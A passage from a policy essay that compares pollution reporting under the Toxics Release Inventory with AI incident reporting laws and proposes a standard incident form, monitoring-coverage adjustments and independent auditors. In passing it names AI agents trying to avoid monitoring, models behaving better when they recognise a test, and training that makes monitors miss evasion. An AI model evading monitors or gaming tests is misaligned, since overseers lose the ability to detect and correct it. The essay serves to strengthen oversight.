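Penalties kept companies outside the 33/50 programme in the data, since they had no other reason to file. EPA's *TRI Data Considerations* reports more than 3,500 enforcement actions since the inventory began. TRI fines can build up daily, so at today's maximum of $71,545 a day, a plant that fails to file a form could in theory owe $26 million after a year. California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but its text does not multiply them by the day. For an AI developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of one year's revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but the penalty clauses in the California and New York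 laws cover only large developers.

Chemical companies also had trade secrets to protect, but the TRI limited what they could keep confidential about releases. Industry groups repeatedly defeated proposals to make plants report how much of each chemical they used, arguing that this would expose trade secrets and add paperwork. The TRI therefore provided the release data that 33/50 needed, but not the usage data that would have shown more about prevention.

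AI developers have more freedom to withhold information. SB 53 lets them redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years, but no official has to approve a redaction. Illinois gives developers even more freedom by letting them redact the audit report before sending it to the state. DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to see the full version. A better rule would require developers to give the regulator everything and let them ask for parts to stay confidential.

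### Measurements from outside the company

Researchers could check companies' own reports against data from air monitors and utilities' fuel records. Some similar checks already exist for AI. Government institutes test models, independent trackers measure how agents behave, and website owners have their own records of who broke in. Outside researchers found the edits to the German coding wiki this way.

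SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents too, which could become a useful second source. But the state must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's, and the published annual total won't separate the two unless officials choose to. Outsiders also can't see inside a developer's own network, where some of the most worrying behaviour might occur.

### What the TRI lacked

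The TRI did not require companies to measure their releases, and the same gap is more serious for AI. A plant can estimate its releases from what it bought and shipped, but AI developers can't work out from purchase records how often an agent has misbehaved, so they have to look for it. California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines both start only when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. Without a duty to monitor, companies therefore have a mild incentive not to look, because they will have less to report.

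The TRI's methods also changed over time. Graham and Miller cite a study which found that half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 reflected no real drop in waste. For releases, a survey suggested that the share was a tenth or less. The difference may arise because plants did not have to report recycling that was part of the production process, so they could reclassify their recycling that way. Changes in method can also raise the figures. When the paper industry's trade association adopted new ways of estimating methanol emissions for 1994, some mills' figures rose tenfold. EPA advises people studying trends to use only data collected under the same rules.

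AI developers change their tests and monitors far more often than paper mills change their emission factors. When a developer replaces a monitor, for example, it could run both the old and new monitors on the same sample of records and report both counts, so that readers could see how much of a change in the reported count came from the switch.

The EPA's audits of TRI data were occasional, voluntary and confidential. To audit AI reports routinely, auditors would need access to the underlying records, and the reports would need to contain figures specific enough to recheck.

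### How a falling count can hide a rise

Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in one year and 20 in the next. In the first year its monitoring covered 80% of what its agents did, and in the second only 30%. If incidents were as common in the unmonitored activity as in the monitored activity,

estimated incidents = reported incidents ÷ share of activity monitored.

This gives 40 ÷ 0.80 = 50 for the first year and 20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 67 for the second. The estimated number rose by a third even though the reported number halved.

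The estimate depends on its assumption about unmonitored activity. Suppose the company had concentrated its monitoring on its riskiest work, where incidents were three times as common as elsewhere. The unmonitored 20% of activity in the first year would then contain about 3 incidents, and the unmonitored 70% in the second year about 16. The totals would be 43 and 36, so incidents would have fallen after all. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much the company monitored and how it chose what to monitor.

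Monitoring also misses some incidents in the activity it covers. A developer can estimate how many by staging incidents and counting the alerts. If its monitoring caught 90% of the staged incidents in the first year and 60% in the second, the original estimates of 50 and 67 would become 56 and 111. The number of tasks matters too. If the agents carried out 10 million tasks in the first year and 20 million in the second, the rate based on the original estimates would fall from 5 incidents per million tasks to 3.3, although the total rose. The total still matters, because it shows how much harm people are exposed to.

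An outside count would help check this. Suppose website owners and researchers independently found 12 of the second year's incidents, and 4 of them were among the 20 the company reported. The company's reports include a third of what the outsiders found. If they also include a third of all incidents, the total is about 60, close to the original estimate of 67. Conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, so this method tends to give too low a number. It also requires enough detail about each incident to tell whether two reports describe the same one.

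### What the form would ask

Each of these problems calls for a particular field on the form. The entries below continue the example for the second year.

| Field | Example entry | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Model and setting | Internal coding agents, one model version | Improvements in one product hiding problems in another |
| Amount of activity | 20 million tasks | Mistaking growth in use for worse behaviour, or the reverse |
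| Share monitored, and how chosen | 30%, at random | A lower count because the company looked less |
| Staged incidents caught | 60 of 100 | A lower count because the monitor got worse |
| Incidents by type and severity | 14 unauthorised accesses, 5 attempts to avoid monitoring, 1 data breach | Adding trivial and serious cases together |
| Dates for each incident | Occurred, discovered, victims told | Long delays, and double counting with outside reports |
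| Changes of method | New definition; the old one would have given 23 | Reductions that exist only on paper |
| Corrections to earlier years | None | First accounts that turn out to be incomplete |
| Material withheld | Details of staged incidents; regulator has them | Redactions that no official has seen |
| Signature | Chief technology officer | Nobody senior having looked at the numbers |

The row for corrections matters because several of the disclosures in 2026 were incomplete at first. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more about an incident *may* amend its report, and New York's law has the same wording. A yearly form should require developers to make these corrections.

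Most of the numbers on the form are ones a company needs for its own safety work. A developer that can't say what share of its agents' activity it monitors, for example, has a safety problem more serious than the burden of reporting. Staging incidents would cost more. For the catch rates to be comparable, someone would also have to write a common set of incidents for all developers to use, and keep it secret from the models.

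### Who would check the answers

From 2028, SB 315 will require large AI developers in Illinois to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will report on whether the company complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements. According to DLA Piper, the law also requires the auditor to be independent and experienced and to have access to all necessary materials. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a broader shift from transparency to verification, because California, New York and parts of the EU AI Act generally have companies assess and disclose their own risks.

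It is a real advance, but the design has two weaknesses familiar from the pollution studies. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. The audit also checks compliance with the company's own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. This resembles the certification of management systems in the chemical industry, which had no discernible average effect on emissions.

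California's SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties for assessment, and a company might describe an approach that hardly uses them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates this requirement by saying that frameworks must include independent assessments.

Other proposals would give governments more control over the auditors. The draft Great American AI Act, from a Democrat and a Republican in Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" that large developers would hire. The government could remove a bad auditor, but developers would still choose among the licensed ones. Virginia has told state officials to study whether such a system is feasible.

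Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a broader federal law in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers could bear the cost of such rules more easily than small ones, but a power to block training would give the evaluators' findings consequences that METR's reviews have lacked. The plan would still need something like the form above, because evaluators at different companies could otherwise measure different things.

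New York's law already contains part of a solution to the payment problem, because it requires large developers to share the cost of running the state's new office. Lawmakers could extend that levy to pay for auditors whom the office chooses, an arrangement similar to the central pool in Gujarat. The auditors could then draw their own sample of an agent's records, stage their own incidents and check whether their numbers match the company's.

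### Where the comparison breaks down

Adding a stolen set of model weights to a defaced wiki doesn't give a meaningful total the way adding pounds of toluene from two factories does. The difference is smaller than it looks, because pounds were never a good measure of danger. Graham and Miller criticise the TRI for ignoring toxicity and exposure, which gave companies no reason to cut the most harmful releases first. Researchers could correct for that later with toxicity weights. Nobody has comparable weights for AI incidents, and it would be a mistake to invent some just to produce a single score. Separate counts for each type of incident would be enough to see whether that type was becoming more common.

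A bigger difference is that catastrophes are rare. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, ten years without one could still mean a yearly chance as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.74^10 is about 0.05). A record of no disasters is therefore weak evidence that developers are safe. Even the less serious incidents in the example are rare. If there are 50 in 10 million tasks, a random check of 1% of tasks would find 0.5 incidents on average.

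AI reporting has to rely on warning signs, such as attempts to avoid monitoring, and nobody knows how closely these are related to the risk of a catastrophe. The Toxics Release Inventory has the same limitation, since a plant with low routine releases could still have an accident like the one at Bhopal.

Toluene reported in 1988 was the same substance as toluene reported in 1995, but AI tests change along with the models. A benchmark that every new model passes no longer measures differences between them, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Running the old and new tests on the same model can link results from two years, much as statisticians link price indices when the goods in the shops change. But each link adds error, so a comparison over five years would be much less reliable than one over a single year.

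The comparison between 33/50 and AI pledges is weakest on the control group. Evaluators of 33/50 could compare participants with thousands of other companies. If three of six frontier developers signed a pledge and were the three that improved most, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20, because there are only 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. Better reporting can't fix this because it doesn't increase the number of companies.

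Experiments within a company would be more informative. A developer could introduce a new safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its internal teams and compare their incidents with the other half's. This would not show whether the company adopted the safeguard because of its pledge, but it would show whether the safeguard works, which may be more useful to know.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

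Counts of incidents and shares of activity reveal little about how to build a model, and chemical companies stayed in business while publishing far more detail about each plant. Some developers will still argue that the form would expose their secrets, and for a few fields they would be right. A published table of which staged attacks a monitor misses would help anyone planning a real one, and competitors might infer from the exact number of tasks how well a product was selling. The regulator could see those figures in full and publish them in broad ranges, as the TRI does for chemicals kept on site.

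A second worry is that companies will be less candid if every admission goes to the government. Reporting an incident under SB 53 could expose a developer to a fine, since the incident may show that it failed to follow its own framework. Engineers who know this might write less down. The TRI mostly avoided the problem by penalising missing or false forms rather than large releases, and an AI law could promise not to use a prompt and complete report as grounds for a penalty. The promise would need limits, or a company could escape responsibility for gross negligence by reporting it. Voluntary reporting also discourages candour, because a company that publishes its incidents looks worse than a rival that doesn't. Requiring both to report removes that disadvantage.

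SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who reports a danger may have to rely on more general whistleblower law.

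The hardest objection to answer is that companies will improve only what they have to report. The TRI gives good grounds for this concern. Its first list of chemicals combined lists that New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up for their own purposes, and a manufacturer could make its figures look better by switching to an unlisted toxic chemical. Executives who wanted to get off the published lists of top polluters before the next edition also preferred quick fixes to redesigning their processes.

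AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument favours a short reporting form that the regulator can revise, and it is a reason not to attach rewards or penalties to the counts. Free-text descriptions of new kinds of failure would also help, as would auditors who can look beyond the listed categories. Even with these features, a developer under pressure to report fewer attempts by its models to avoid monitoring could train them until the monitor no longer detected the attempts. The lower count would look like progress unless the staged incidents or the auditors revealed the problem.
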